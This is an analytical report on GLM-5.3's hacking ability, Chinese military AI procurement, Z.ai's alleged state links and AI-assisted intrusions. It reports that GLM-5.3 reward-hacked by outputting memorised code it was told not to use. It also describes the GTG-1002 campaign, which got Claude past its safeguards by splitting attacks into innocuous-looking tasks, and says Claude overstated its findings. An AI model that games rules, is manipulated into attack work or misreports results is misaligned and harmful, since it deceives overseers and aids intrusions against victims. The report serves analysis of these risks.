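CyberGym may have a similar weakness. It uses real software vulnerabilities that maintainers have since fixed, so a model that has memorised the fixed code has a clue to where the mistake was. To guard against cheating, Z.ai deleted the version history from the test machines and limited the model to a short list of websites, such as those it needed to install tools. But Irregular warns that cutting off the internet doesn't remove what a model has memorised.

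Recalled code gave GLM-5.3 an early clue in some runs, but in others it only supported a finding that the model had already made, so it would be wrong to dismiss 80% of its successes. Irregular has also seen closed models recall code, so American models' scores on such tests are probably too high as well. This recall is a good reason to doubt how well any of these models would find flaws in unfamiliar code, but a much weaker reason to think that GLM-5.3 is worse than its rivals, unless it relies on memory more than they do.

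In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly output such code anyway and used it to get the right answers. Irregular regards this as reward hacking, which means getting the rewarded result while ignoring a rule the task depends on. It warns that rewarding such answers in training could teach a model to break more instructions. This matters particularly for GLM-5.3 because all of its gains came from post-training.

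Previously unknown flaws are better evidence of a model's ability to find bugs. Z.ai said GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real software projects, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). They included flaws in operating systems and browser engines, some about 40 years old. The count depends on Z.ai's own checking until the projects' maintainers confirm it, much like Anthropic's claim of "thousands" in April.

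Anthropic's findings have since given some support to Z.ai's claim. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic had human researchers use GLM-5.3 to look for unknown vulnerabilities, and that in one session the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine. Other sessions found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in the software of network-connected devices. These results show that GLM-5.3 can find new flaws, but they don't include a success rate.

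### Building exploits

GLM-5.3 was well behind the best American models of the summer at developing exploits, according to Z.ai's own results. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, completing an average of 8.7 of the 16 steps per flaw, compared with about 12.5 for the Anthropic model. On ExploitGym it built roughly half as many exploits as Fable 5 and fewer than half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The comparison with April's models looks very different. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July test. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that the model averaged 9.55 steps, or 60%, without hints in the benchmark's own results.

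The results on the ExploitGym benchmark are similar. A model is given an input that triggers a real flaw and has to extend it into a working exploit. The flaws are in ordinary programs, Chrome's V8 engine, and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The benchmark's paper, *ExploitGym*, reports working exploits for 157 of 898 flaws (17%) with Mythos Preview and 120 (13%) with GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 exploited 130 of the 869 flaws that Z.ai used (15%). By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 performs about as well as the American models from April, but worse than newer ones.

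However, scores from different set-ups are only roughly comparable. GPT-5.5 averaged 4.30 steps, or 27%, in ExploitBench's own results, but scored 40.7% when CAISI tested it. The 3-point gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview means little when the set-up can change a score by 14 points. Z.ai also counted a step as reached if the model managed it in any one of three versions of a task, which gives a higher score than averaging the three versions.

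In the ExploitGym comparison with Kimi K3, which built 70 exploits in 6 hours, GLM-5.3 could write almost three times as much before its time ran out. Z.ai adjusted the time limits for each model's writing speed, which it assumed was 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. ExploitBench limits turns instead of hours, and GLM-5.3 still beat Kimi K3 there by 54.4% to 32.2%, so its speed advantage doesn't account for the whole difference.

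Anthropic avoided much of this uncertainty by testing both models itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with the exploit-building ability of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (13.7%), according to Kumari and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

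To see whether a gap of 1.5 percentage points means anything, suppose that the two models are equally good and that every attempt is independent of the others. The best estimate of their shared success rate is then p = 106 / 820, or 12.9%. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a gap due to chance, is

√(p(1 − p)(1/410 + 1/410)) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

The observed gap is only about 0.6 of that. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large in roughly half of such tests, so the result gives little reason to think that Mythos Preview is better.

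It doesn't prove they are equal either. The 95% interval for the difference runs from GLM-5.3 being 3 points better than Mythos Preview to being 6 points worse. If GLM-5.3 were 6 points worse, Mythos Preview would succeed about 60% more often.

The comparison is even less certain because the attempts are probably not independent. ExploitBench has 41 flaws and each model made 410 attempts, so each most likely had ten attempts at each flaw. Some flaws are much easier to exploit than others, so attempts at the same flaw will tend to end the same way. If all ten always did, the test would contain only 41 independent results and the standard error would rise from 2.3 points to 7.4. Both models faced the same flaws, which reduces the error somewhat. This dependence makes it even harder to say that Mythos Preview is ahead, and also harder to rule out a substantial difference.

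The totals also don't show how many different flaws each model could exploit. Fifty successes could come from five flaws that GLM-5.3 exploited every time, or they could be spread over all 41. An attacker can try ten times and keep the one exploit that works, so the number of different flaws matters more to them than the success rate per attempt. In the creators' own tests, Mythos Preview had exploited 18 different flaws, or 21 when Anthropic counted the runs with occasional hints.

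Anthropic also used an internal benchmark in which the model has to take control of what a program does next. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded on 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero, Tom's Hardware reports. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 also failed every task, according to Kumari. Four successes in 100 against none could easily be luck in a comparison of two models, but luck is a poor explanation when four other models all scored zero. The result is strong evidence because Z.ai had never seen the benchmark and so could not have prepared GLM-5.3 for it.

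Anthropic, which ran the tests, has an interest in making GLM-5.3 look dangerous. It sells closed models, calls for more regulation of AI and, as Tom's Hardware points out, was preparing to go public when it warned about a free competitor. But it has little to gain commercially from telling customers that a cheap Chinese model equals one it had thought too dangerous to release. A company also usually knows how to get the best out of its own model, which would tend to favour Mythos Preview in a direct comparison.

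CAISI's independent assessment, published on 17 September, supports the same conclusion. CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues report. It also put the model about four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Four months before the August launch is mid-April, the time of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The estimated lag is therefore compatible with the claim that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, because CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with the best American models of September rather than the best one of April.

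The June results left open whether Z.ai would match Mythos Preview in mid-August, with the same lag it had behind Opus 4.6, or only around March 2027, on the older trend. Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after Mythos Preview, helps to settle that question. At least in building exploits, Z.ai seems to have made the same jump as Anthropic and stayed a little over four months behind.

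### Long attacks

GLM-5.3 did much worse when it had to carry out a whole attack. In October, Irregular reported that the model had completed 3 of 13 scenarios in CyScenarioBench at least once each. In separate assessments, GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 12 of 12, according to Realtid's Swedish report *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. The tests were not identical, so the percentages (23%, 90% and 100%) are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too big for that alone to explain. Even if Astra had faced three more scenarios and failed them all, it would still have completed 9 of 13.

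The three successes came in scenarios that draw on real incidents and require the model to choose a route, coordinate interdependent steps and recover from failures. Help Net Security reports that GLM-5.3 started from a foothold in one application, reached internal services, built alternative connections through the network and worked across several machines at once. It also wrote and repaired its own scripts to extract the data. Irregular had never recorded a better result for an open-weight model.

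The results on long attacks differ from the exploit results partly because GLM-5.3 was compared with different American models. Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview, which dates from April, whereas Irregular used Astra and Argon, which are both newer than GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 also trails newer American models on exploits, according to Z.ai's own figures. It would probably have trailed by less on long attacks if Irregular had compared it with Mythos Preview.

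The gap probably would not have disappeared, though. AISI had already found GLM-5.2 further behind on simulated networks than on narrow tasks, and GLM-5.3 has the same base model. Closed models began solving Irregular's scenarios with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The first open-weight model to solve them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, was released about seven months later. That lag is longer than CAISI's four months and close to Barry's later estimate of 6 to 7 months.

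Long attacks magnify small differences between models. If an attack has 32 steps, like The Last Ones, and every step has to succeed, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 52% of attempts (0.98^32). At 95% per step, it completes only 19%. The two models would look almost the same in a test of single steps, but one would finish the attack nearly three times as often. In real attacks, a failed step doesn't always end the attempt, because the model can retry it, but only if it detects the failure and keeps track of what it has already tried.

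In ExploitBench, the model knows where the flaw is, works on one program and quickly learns whether its latest attempt crashed V8 or read the right piece of memory. In a network attack, it has to work out what to attack, and a wrong choice may look fine until many steps later. This difference probably affects training too. A program can check an exploit automatically in minutes, so a lab can give a model a lot of practice at building exploits. A long attack takes hours, and a failure at the end gives little indication of which earlier decision was wrong. Z.ai has not said how much of each kind of practice GLM-5.3 had, but post-training would probably improve exploit building first.

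The same weakness may show in the ExploitGym scores. When the time limit rose from 2 hours to 6, GLM-5.3 went from 105 exploits to 130, a gain of 24%, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each gained about 36%. The American models may use extra time better. This is weak evidence, since those scores came from a different set-up and Kimi K3, which writes more slowly, nearly doubled its total.

The deficit matters more to a beginner than to a skilled team. A beginner who wants a model to break into a company on its own would do far better with Astra, if OpenAI's safeguards didn't prevent it. A skilled team can plan the attack itself and use GLM-5.3 only for the exploits, where the model is strongest. Anthropic's researchers tried something like this with GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version. They gave it public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and a second known flaw, and it chained the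 two into a working exploit. According to Kumari, this took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's time, and cost $20.40.

GLM-5.3's safeguards are too weak to prevent such use, since Fasano and colleagues bypassed them with simple techniques in most of their simulated tests. But the full model has 753 billion parameters, so running it privately takes a great deal of computing power, which would stop most petty criminals but not an intelligence service.

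## The Chinese state's interest: military tenders, Z.ai's contacts and 360's vulnerability finder

Military purchasing notices show what Chinese officials want from models like GLM-5.3, which test scores don't. Several of these notices appear in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which two committees of the US House of Representatives released on 20 November. The committees also made allegations about Z.ai itself but published much less evidence for them.

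### Five purchasing notices

Only one of the five notices described in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) concerns hacking:

| Date | Models named | What the military wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM | Models on a military office network, with scope to adapt them locally |
| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" |
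| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Models for building software and AI agents on a network without internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" |

The October 2024 notice shows that at least one military office wanted Z.ai's models, but it doesn't show that the company took part. Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, already offered some models for download, so a contractor could have installed one without the company's help.

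In January 2026 the Chinese military sought servers for development work on a command system. The servers had to support both DeepSeek and Qwen, Alibaba's model family. Being able to switch between models would make the military less dependent on any one developer.

The May document was a request for comments, which a buyer typically uses to test its requirements with suppliers before inviting bids. All four model families had to work entirely inside a military network, which is only practical with open-weight models.

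The July notice for a cyber range matters most here. In Chinese military writing, "intelligent" usually means AI does part of the work. "Penetration" is more ambiguous, because security companies also use the word for authorised break-ins that test a client's defences. The military may have wanted an artificial attacker for its defenders to practise against, a tool for its own attackers to rehearse with, or both.

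An older notice makes it unlikely that Mythos Preview prompted this request. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes a cyber range that a military unit in Anhui Province sought in March 2025, thirteen months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The unit wanted the range to work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and to offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", two phrases that also appear in the July 2026 notice. DeepSeek's models were poor at hacking in 2025, so the unit probably didn't expect a system that could build browser exploits by itself. The July notice may continue the Anhui project or copy its text, in which case the two notices are not independent signs of demand.

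The choice of DeepSeek is also odd if the military wanted the model that was best at hacking. GLM-5.2 had been available for more than three weeks by 10 July, and both British and American government testers found it better at hacking than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Perhaps whoever wrote the notice had settled on DeepSeek months earlier. Nothing in the notice suggests that military buyers were closely following the most capable models.

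### From a request to a working system

None of the five notices shows that a supplier delivered anything. IANS reports that the House committees did not identify a live operation in which the Chinese military used DeepSeek.

Award notices are somewhat better evidence, because they at least show that the military chose a supplier. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024, and found that 1,560 organisations had won at least one contract.

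The military's interest in DeepSeek goes well beyond the notices in the House report. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of notices over six months that specified tools based on DeepSeek, and private companies had won most of the contracts to build them. These notices are still a tiny share of military purchasing, as the platform they were posted on carries around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months.

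Cheung and Lau also found that some Chinese military researchers warned that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes gave unstable or overly aggressive advice on which targets to attack. Others feared that outsiders could manipulate open-source systems. Bad targeting advice would worry a battlefield commander much more than a hacker, who can usually discard a bad suggestion and ask again. An unreliable model may therefore be useful in cyber operations before the military trusts it with weapons.

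In December 2025 the Pentagon wrote that language models could help the Chinese military with "coding tasks to assist cyber operations", according to DefenseScoop (2025). The Pentagon added that China uses military-civil fusion, a policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work, to bring private advances in AI into military systems. The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the Chinese military "very likely" uses models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others. The Pentagon was describing a potential use and Recorded Future was giving an estimate, so neither statement documents a particular hacking operation.

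Qian warns in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many American accounts of Chinese AI mistake ambitions for achievements. The July notice could easily be misread this way, since it describes a system somebody wanted to have. Still, the repeated request for "intelligent attack" in the notices is good evidence that at least some units want AI in their hacking exercises.

### The committees' case for a ban

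The House report is mainly about American companies. John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of the Select Committee on China and the Homeland Security Committee, began the inquiry in April 2026 because Airbnb, the software company Anysphere and later the delivery company DoorDash were using Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword, which the Homeland Security Committee published, they compare the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove.

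The lawmakers make 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. IANS adds that they want a standard that would let buyers find out which model underlies a product sold under another name.

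The purchasing notices show that the Chinese military wants the same model families that American companies use, but not that Airbnb's copy of Qwen, which the company says it runs on servers in the United States, sends anything to China or behaves badly. The committees need other evidence for that, and they argue separately that Chinese developers answer to Beijing.

Politicians who want a ban also have reason to choose the most alarming notices. But researchers can check a public notice, and McFaul and Bresnick found the Anhui one in their own collection seven months before the House report. They also advocate a policy, tighter controls on American chips, but acknowledge that public documents give "limited visibility" into the military's offensive cyber capabilities and don't support comprehensive claims about its adoption of AI.

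### Z.ai's contacts with the military and intelligence services

The committees' most serious allegation about Z.ai, as reported by IANS, is that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force visited its Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understand that the bureau's work includes intercepting communications, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company.

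American intelligence agencies use "moderate confidence" for a judgement that is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated enough for a higher rating. The committees may use the phrase more loosely. They applied it to the claim that a channel exists, which is inferred from the visits, and did not say what anyone discussed. The visitors could have asked for help with hacking, negotiated an office contract or inspected the company's security. Nothing published connects the latest visit to Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 in August, though the timing looks suggestive.

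The published annex on the visits takes up less than a page. The report also has a classified annex, and the committees received classified briefings, so the committees may know more than they can publish. Until they publish more, outsiders can't check the allegation.

The US government had already restricted Z.ai's access to American technology in 2025, after alleging that the company had aided the Chinese military with AI research. Z.ai responded that the decision "lacked factual basis" and would not substantially affect its business. Base's sanctions-screening record, *Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Co., Ltd*, first shows the company on an American list on 16 January 2025.

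The restriction places Z.ai on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so exporters need a licence to supply it with goods and technology covered by American export rules. The list does not stop Americans from downloading GLM-5.3. Base found no match for Z.ai on the Treasury's main sanctions list. A listing there would generally bar Americans from dealing with the company.

Z.ai's founders had an older, better-documented link to an institute that Britain accuses of serving Chinese intelligence. Bloomberg found it in a 78-page research report on a Chinese government website, according to The Straits Times' *Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute*. The project ran from 2018 to 2021 with a budget of 2.94 million yuan (about $440,000), funded by China's National Natural Science Foundation and the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI). On 30 September 2026 MI5,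 Britain's domestic security service, said in an alert that CGTRI had "very strong ties" to the Ministry of State Security and existed mainly to fund research useful for espionage.

Four of Z.ai's five founders took part. Li Juanzi, a Tsinghua professor, led the project with a CGTRI engineer and a professor from Southeast University. The report credits three other founders, including chief executive Zhang Peng, with papers, patents or software. The team wanted to analyse social media posts, detect important events and map people's connections, and planned a knowledge base of "China-related key persons". James Mulvenon, an intelligence researcher at the American contractor Pamir Consulting, said the ministry had "an obvious interest" in such work.

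The founders' involvement is hard to dispute because these documents come from the researchers themselves, but its significance is less clear. The research was about surveillance, not hacking, and it began before Z.ai existed. Chinese academics might take money from CGTRI without knowing who was behind it. The newspaper notes that nobody has shown what the founders knew, and MI5's alert did not mention Z.ai. The Chinese embassy in Britain called the allegations against CGTRI "baseless". Neither Z.ai nor the four founders answered Bloomberg's questions.

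Even so, an institute like this could be one route from a university laboratory to a spy service. Recorded Future (2025) studied another institute, BIETA, and concluded that the Ministry of State Security very likely develops technology and distributes it to the people who carry out intrusions. CGTRI could play a similar role, but the BIETA study is not evidence that anyone passed on a GLM model this way.

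### 360's answer to Mythos

In June 2026 the Beijing security company 360 presented two AI products, Tulongfeng and Yitianzhen. *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* (Fadilpašić, 2026) quotes the company as saying that China "cannot afford to wait". Tulongfeng looks for software vulnerabilities. Yitianzhen automates defence and the response to break-ins, according to OODA Loop's *China’s Mythos Moment*.

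360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" at a security conference. He argued that if only American organisations had such a tool, China would face "one-way transparency", because they could find flaws in Chinese systems but China could not find flaws in theirs. The argument is partly about defence, since a Chinese company that finds a flaw first can repair it. But the nuclear comparison also suggests deterrence, which depends on being able to strike back.

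360 claimed that its AI had found more than 3,400 vulnerabilities and that Chinese authorities had validated over 100 of them, or about 3%. Nobody outside China has verified either number. The counts also don't show how serious the vulnerabilities are or whether other tools would have found them. 360 sells security products, so it benefits from calling a foreign rival a weapon of mass destruction and its own product the remedy.

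The comparison with Mythos is weak even if the figures are right, because 360 counted flaws found rather than exploits built. OODA Loop argues that it is "only a small step" from finding flaws to building exploits, but GLM-5.2 never got that far in the government tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did two months later, so 360 might too, though it has published nothing comparable.

360 says Chinese authorities validated more than 100 flaws that its AI found. Authorities can only validate a flaw if somebody shows it to them, so if 360's account is accurate, officials have seen those flaws.

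### The 2021 rule on reporting vulnerabilities

Many such discoveries would go to the state anyway under Chinese law. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security and the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) issued the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, which took effect on 1 September 2021.

The main duty falls on companies that provide hardware or software in China. When one of them learns of a flaw in its product, it must check the flaw and assess how much harm it could do. Within two days it must report the flaw to the industry ministry's database, including the affected versions and technical details. It must repair the flaw and tell customers what to do. The ministry then passes the report to the national computer emergency centre and to a centre under the Ministry of Public Security.

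The rule encourages, but does not require, researchers who find a flaw in somebody else's product to tell the provider and report it to several state databases. One of these belongs to the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which is part of the Ministry of State Security. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the provider has repaired it, and they may not publish tools for exploiting it. They also may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's provider.

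Officials can defend most of this as ordinary security policy. A government that learns of a flaw early can protect hospitals and power stations, and withholding the details until a fix exists keeps them from criminals. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets a shorter deadline of 24 hours, but only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. China's two-day deadline also covers flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. Intelligence services value those flaws most because the victims have no reason to look for an attack.

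The Log4j case shows how much pressure companies can face beyond their written duty. In November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a component used in a huge number of programs worldwide, and told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains it. Log4j was not Alibaba's product, and the rule encourages telling a product's maintainers. Yet Chinese media reported that the industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not reported the flaw to the ministry promptly.

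AI makes the rule more valuable to the state by increasing the number of reports. If companies report r flaws a month and providers take an average of t months to repair them, then at any given time the state knows of about

r × t

unrepaired flaws. Suppose human researchers report 20 a month and repairs take three months. The state would then have a stock of about 60. With the same repair time, 1,000 reports a month would give it 3,000. Repairs would probably also slow down, because the same few maintainers would have to deal with fifty times as many reports.

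Most of those flaws would be useless for spying, and some would be in products that no target uses. But if only 1% led to reliable exploits, a stock of 3,000 would yield 30. Models such as GLM-5.3 reduce the work of finding those 30. The state can benefit without owning a laboratory or ordering an attack, because it can collect the results of research that private companies pay for.

Such a stock stays useful only for a limited time, because American companies are searching much of the same software with their own models, and each flaw they repair drops out of the stock. The rule doesn't require any agency to use the reports for attacks, and a published database entry doesn't prove that spies saw the flaw early. The risk is that the state could exploit a flaw in the weeks or months between receiving the report and the repair.

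### The dispute over Z.ai's ledger

Z.ai gave the public an unusual view of this process when it launched GLM-5.3. On 14 August it opened an online ledger of the 2,436 vulnerabilities that it said its models had found. Axios reported that more than 1,000 were of critical or high severity, but Z.ai's own category was broader, covering medium to high. According to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, the company said it had publicly disclosed 53 of the findings and was keeping the rest secret while it notified the affected projects.

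Garnaut Global, a consulting firm that studies China, claims in a report that Bloomberg reviewed that Z.ai told the affected companies about only 5% of the flaws, or roughly 120. After ten days, Garnaut says, Z.ai took the ledger down and posted a notice that the Chinese government would manage the flaws through several databases, including one run by the Ministry of State Security. The firm concluded that Z.ai had given the ministry, China's main cyberespionage agency, access to the vulnerabilities instead of sharing them with the companies.

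Some of the differences between the two accounts can be reconciled. Z.ai says the flaws are in 269 open-source projects, while Garnaut lists software from Microsoft, Intel and Google. Both could be right, since those companies maintain large open-source projects. The figures of 53 findings disclosed to the public and about 120 disclosed to the affected companies are also compatible, because a company normally hears about a flaw before the public does.

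The low number of notifications is also weak evidence if it dates from the ledger's ten days online. Reporting 2,436 flaws takes time, and a careful company would start with the most serious ones. Z.ai may have told many more companies since then. John Garnaut and Matt Pottinger, who run Garnaut Global, are former national security officials from Australia and the United States, and their business depends on clients who worry about China. Bloomberg reviewed the report, but that does not amount to checking each flaw with its maintainer. Microsoft declined to comment, and Intel and Google's parent company did not respond.

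The replacement notice is harder to dismiss. If Garnaut describes it correctly, Z.ai announced that its findings would go into a database run by an intelligence service. The 2021 rule encourages this, so a secret arrangement isn't needed to explain it. But the rule also allowed Z.ai to inform Microsoft, Intel and Google, so it doesn't explain why the company would have left most of them uninformed, if it did. The maintainers could settle much of the dispute by publishing when, if ever, Z.ai contacted them.

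### Whether China wants these tools for attack or defence

Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, presents China as the potential victim. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) describes an article he published in the internet regulator's journal in September. Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He wrote that some countries and organisations could now find many flaws, connect them into attack paths and carry out complex break-ins, and that this threatened China's critical infrastructure.

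Chen did not claim that anybody had used either model against China, and he did not discuss China's own hacking. Hacking was only one of six AI risks he listed, starting with threats to the Communist Party's political control. His fear is still credible, since the Five Eyes governments had issued a similar warning about frontier models in June. But Chen, who warned of "vulnerability industrialization," also oversees a database that collects vulnerabilities from Chinese companies, and he has no reason to advertise its offensive uses.

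Much of the documented demand fits the defensive account. Most of the five notices have nothing to do with hacking, and any army would keep its AI off the internet. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, research on the wider set of military requests found cyber defence among the uses being tested. Soldiers learning to stop automated attacks need something to practise against, so even a range with "intelligent attack" could be for defenders. Chinese offices also run a lot of Western software, and finding its flaws can protect them.

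There is also evidence for the offensive account. McFaul and Bresnick list cyber offence among the tasks for which the Chinese military is experimenting with language models. Martin mentions leaked technical documents that, if genuine, appear to show a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing attacks on critical infrastructure in neighbouring countries, and potentially for training AI to support such attacks. The Anhui notice also counts against the idea that China was simply responding to Mythos.

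OODA Loop goes further and argues that finding flaws overwhelmingly helps attackers, because they need only one while defenders must repair all the serious ones. This is too strong as a general rule, because attackers can't use a repaired flaw against anyone who has installed the patch. The advantage depends on who learns of the flaw first and how fast they act.

How a flaw is handled after its discovery is therefore better evidence of purpose than words such as "intelligent attack". A defender wants the manufacturer to repair the flaw, because Chinese computers running the same software stay exposed until it does, while a spy service wants to keep the manufacturer from learning of it. The tenders, the leaked documents and the reporting rule make it likely that the Chinese state wants AI for both defence and spying. If manufacturers confirm that Z.ai reported most of the 2,436 flaws it found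 to the state but not to them, that would be the strongest evidence yet that the state puts offence first when the two conflict.

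## Intrusions run with AI by Chinese operators or on Chinese models

The military tenders show what Chinese officials wanted to buy. Break-ins are better evidence of what attackers did, as long as the attacker's identity is not confused with the model's origin, since a Chinese spy can use an American model and a criminal anywhere can use a Chinese one.

| Operation | Attacker, according to investigators | Model |
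|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | Claude |
| Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, 2026 | Suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators | DeepSeek V4 Pro, with Anthropic's Claude Code tool |
| Taiwanese government, July 2026 | Taiwan named nobody | Unknown |
| 460 targets, reported in summer 2026 | A Chinese-speaking individual | DeepSeek |
| South Korean banks, September to October 2026 | Unidentified, probably a Chinese-speaking criminal | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, plus GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 |
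| ConnectWise Cloud Backup, 2026 | Storm-0940, a China-aligned group | Not given |
| Over 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, October 2026 | Vapor Panda, a China-linked espionage group | DeepSeek, plus an unidentified model |

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Anthropic's own model. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

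The hackers worked through Claude Code, a program that lets an AI model run commands on a computer. Their own software split each attack into small jobs and handed them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the hackers claimed to be doing defensive security testing. Claude mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

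Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from exploring a network to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen passwords to get further into the network, and decided at the end which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, which is at most about 14% of the total time.

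But the estimate doesn't measure how much the group's success depended on Claude. Anthropic based it on the speed, number and pattern of requests. A model that makes several requests a second will dominate any such count, in which even an important human decision, such as choosing a foreign ministry as the target, counts only once.

Claude also reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check all its findings, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Claude wrote attack code for particular targets, but the operators relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source security tools. The group mainly used Claude for labour and coordination, rather than for the skill at building exploits that made Mythos Preview alarming seven months later.

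Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic didn't name the victims, publish server addresses or malware samples, or explain in its report how it linked the accounts to the Chinese state. Anthropic could read what the hackers asked Claude to do, so its account of the model's role deserves more weight than its attribution. The disclosure was embarrassing because the company's safeguards had failed, but it also advertised how much its model could do.

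China rejects such accusations in general terms. When CrowdStrike, an American security company, called Chinese hackers the biggest espionage threat to technology companies in 2026, the Chinese embassy in Washington replied that China opposes hacking and fights it under its laws. The embassy also objected to "slander" in the name of cybersecurity, according to HuffPost Greece's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερς συνιστούν τη μεγαλύτερη απειλή κατασκοπείας για τις εταιρείες τεχνολογίας* (2026).

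If Anthropic's attribution is right, GTG-1002 is a Chinese state group that got useful work out of a closed American model by deceiving it, but the case is not evidence about Chinese AI.

### DeepSeek and American tools

Chinese models appear much more often in the cases from 2026. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs that show hackers affiliated with the Chinese government using DeepSeek throughout their operations, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write exploit code, and another group, Teleboyi, used it to collect internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third, Huapi, used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, to attack a Taiwanese company's email system.

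TeamT5 says state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI. That is plausible, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, because groups with more work also have more reason to adopt AI. Official Taiwanese figures show a much smaller rise. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) cites 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025, an increase of about 10%. But those figures end before DeepSeek V4 came out, and they count attempts, which are much smaller events than attacks.

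Hackers don't necessarily choose the model that is best at hacking. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, told reporters that DeepSeek was popular because it was fairly powerful and had very weak safeguards. His firm had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model from July, and thinks it costs hackers too much to run. For scanning networks and writing routine scripts, a cheap model with weak safeguards may be more useful than one that is several months more advanced.

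Hackers also still use American models. NDTV reports that a group called Slime22 used Claude Code to move through a Taiwanese technology company's systems. The security firm CyCraft found that a Chinese start-up attacking a Western think tank had used ChatGPT to help build software for decrypting an employee's stolen messages. The start-up had about ten employees and sold hacking tools to at least four groups for 300,000 to 500,000 yuan ($44,500 to $74,000). One customer's activity overlaps with that of Mustang Panda, a group that the US Justice Department says is backed by the Chinese government. A supplier like this can spread AI-assisted tools to several groups, even if none of them has expertise in AI.

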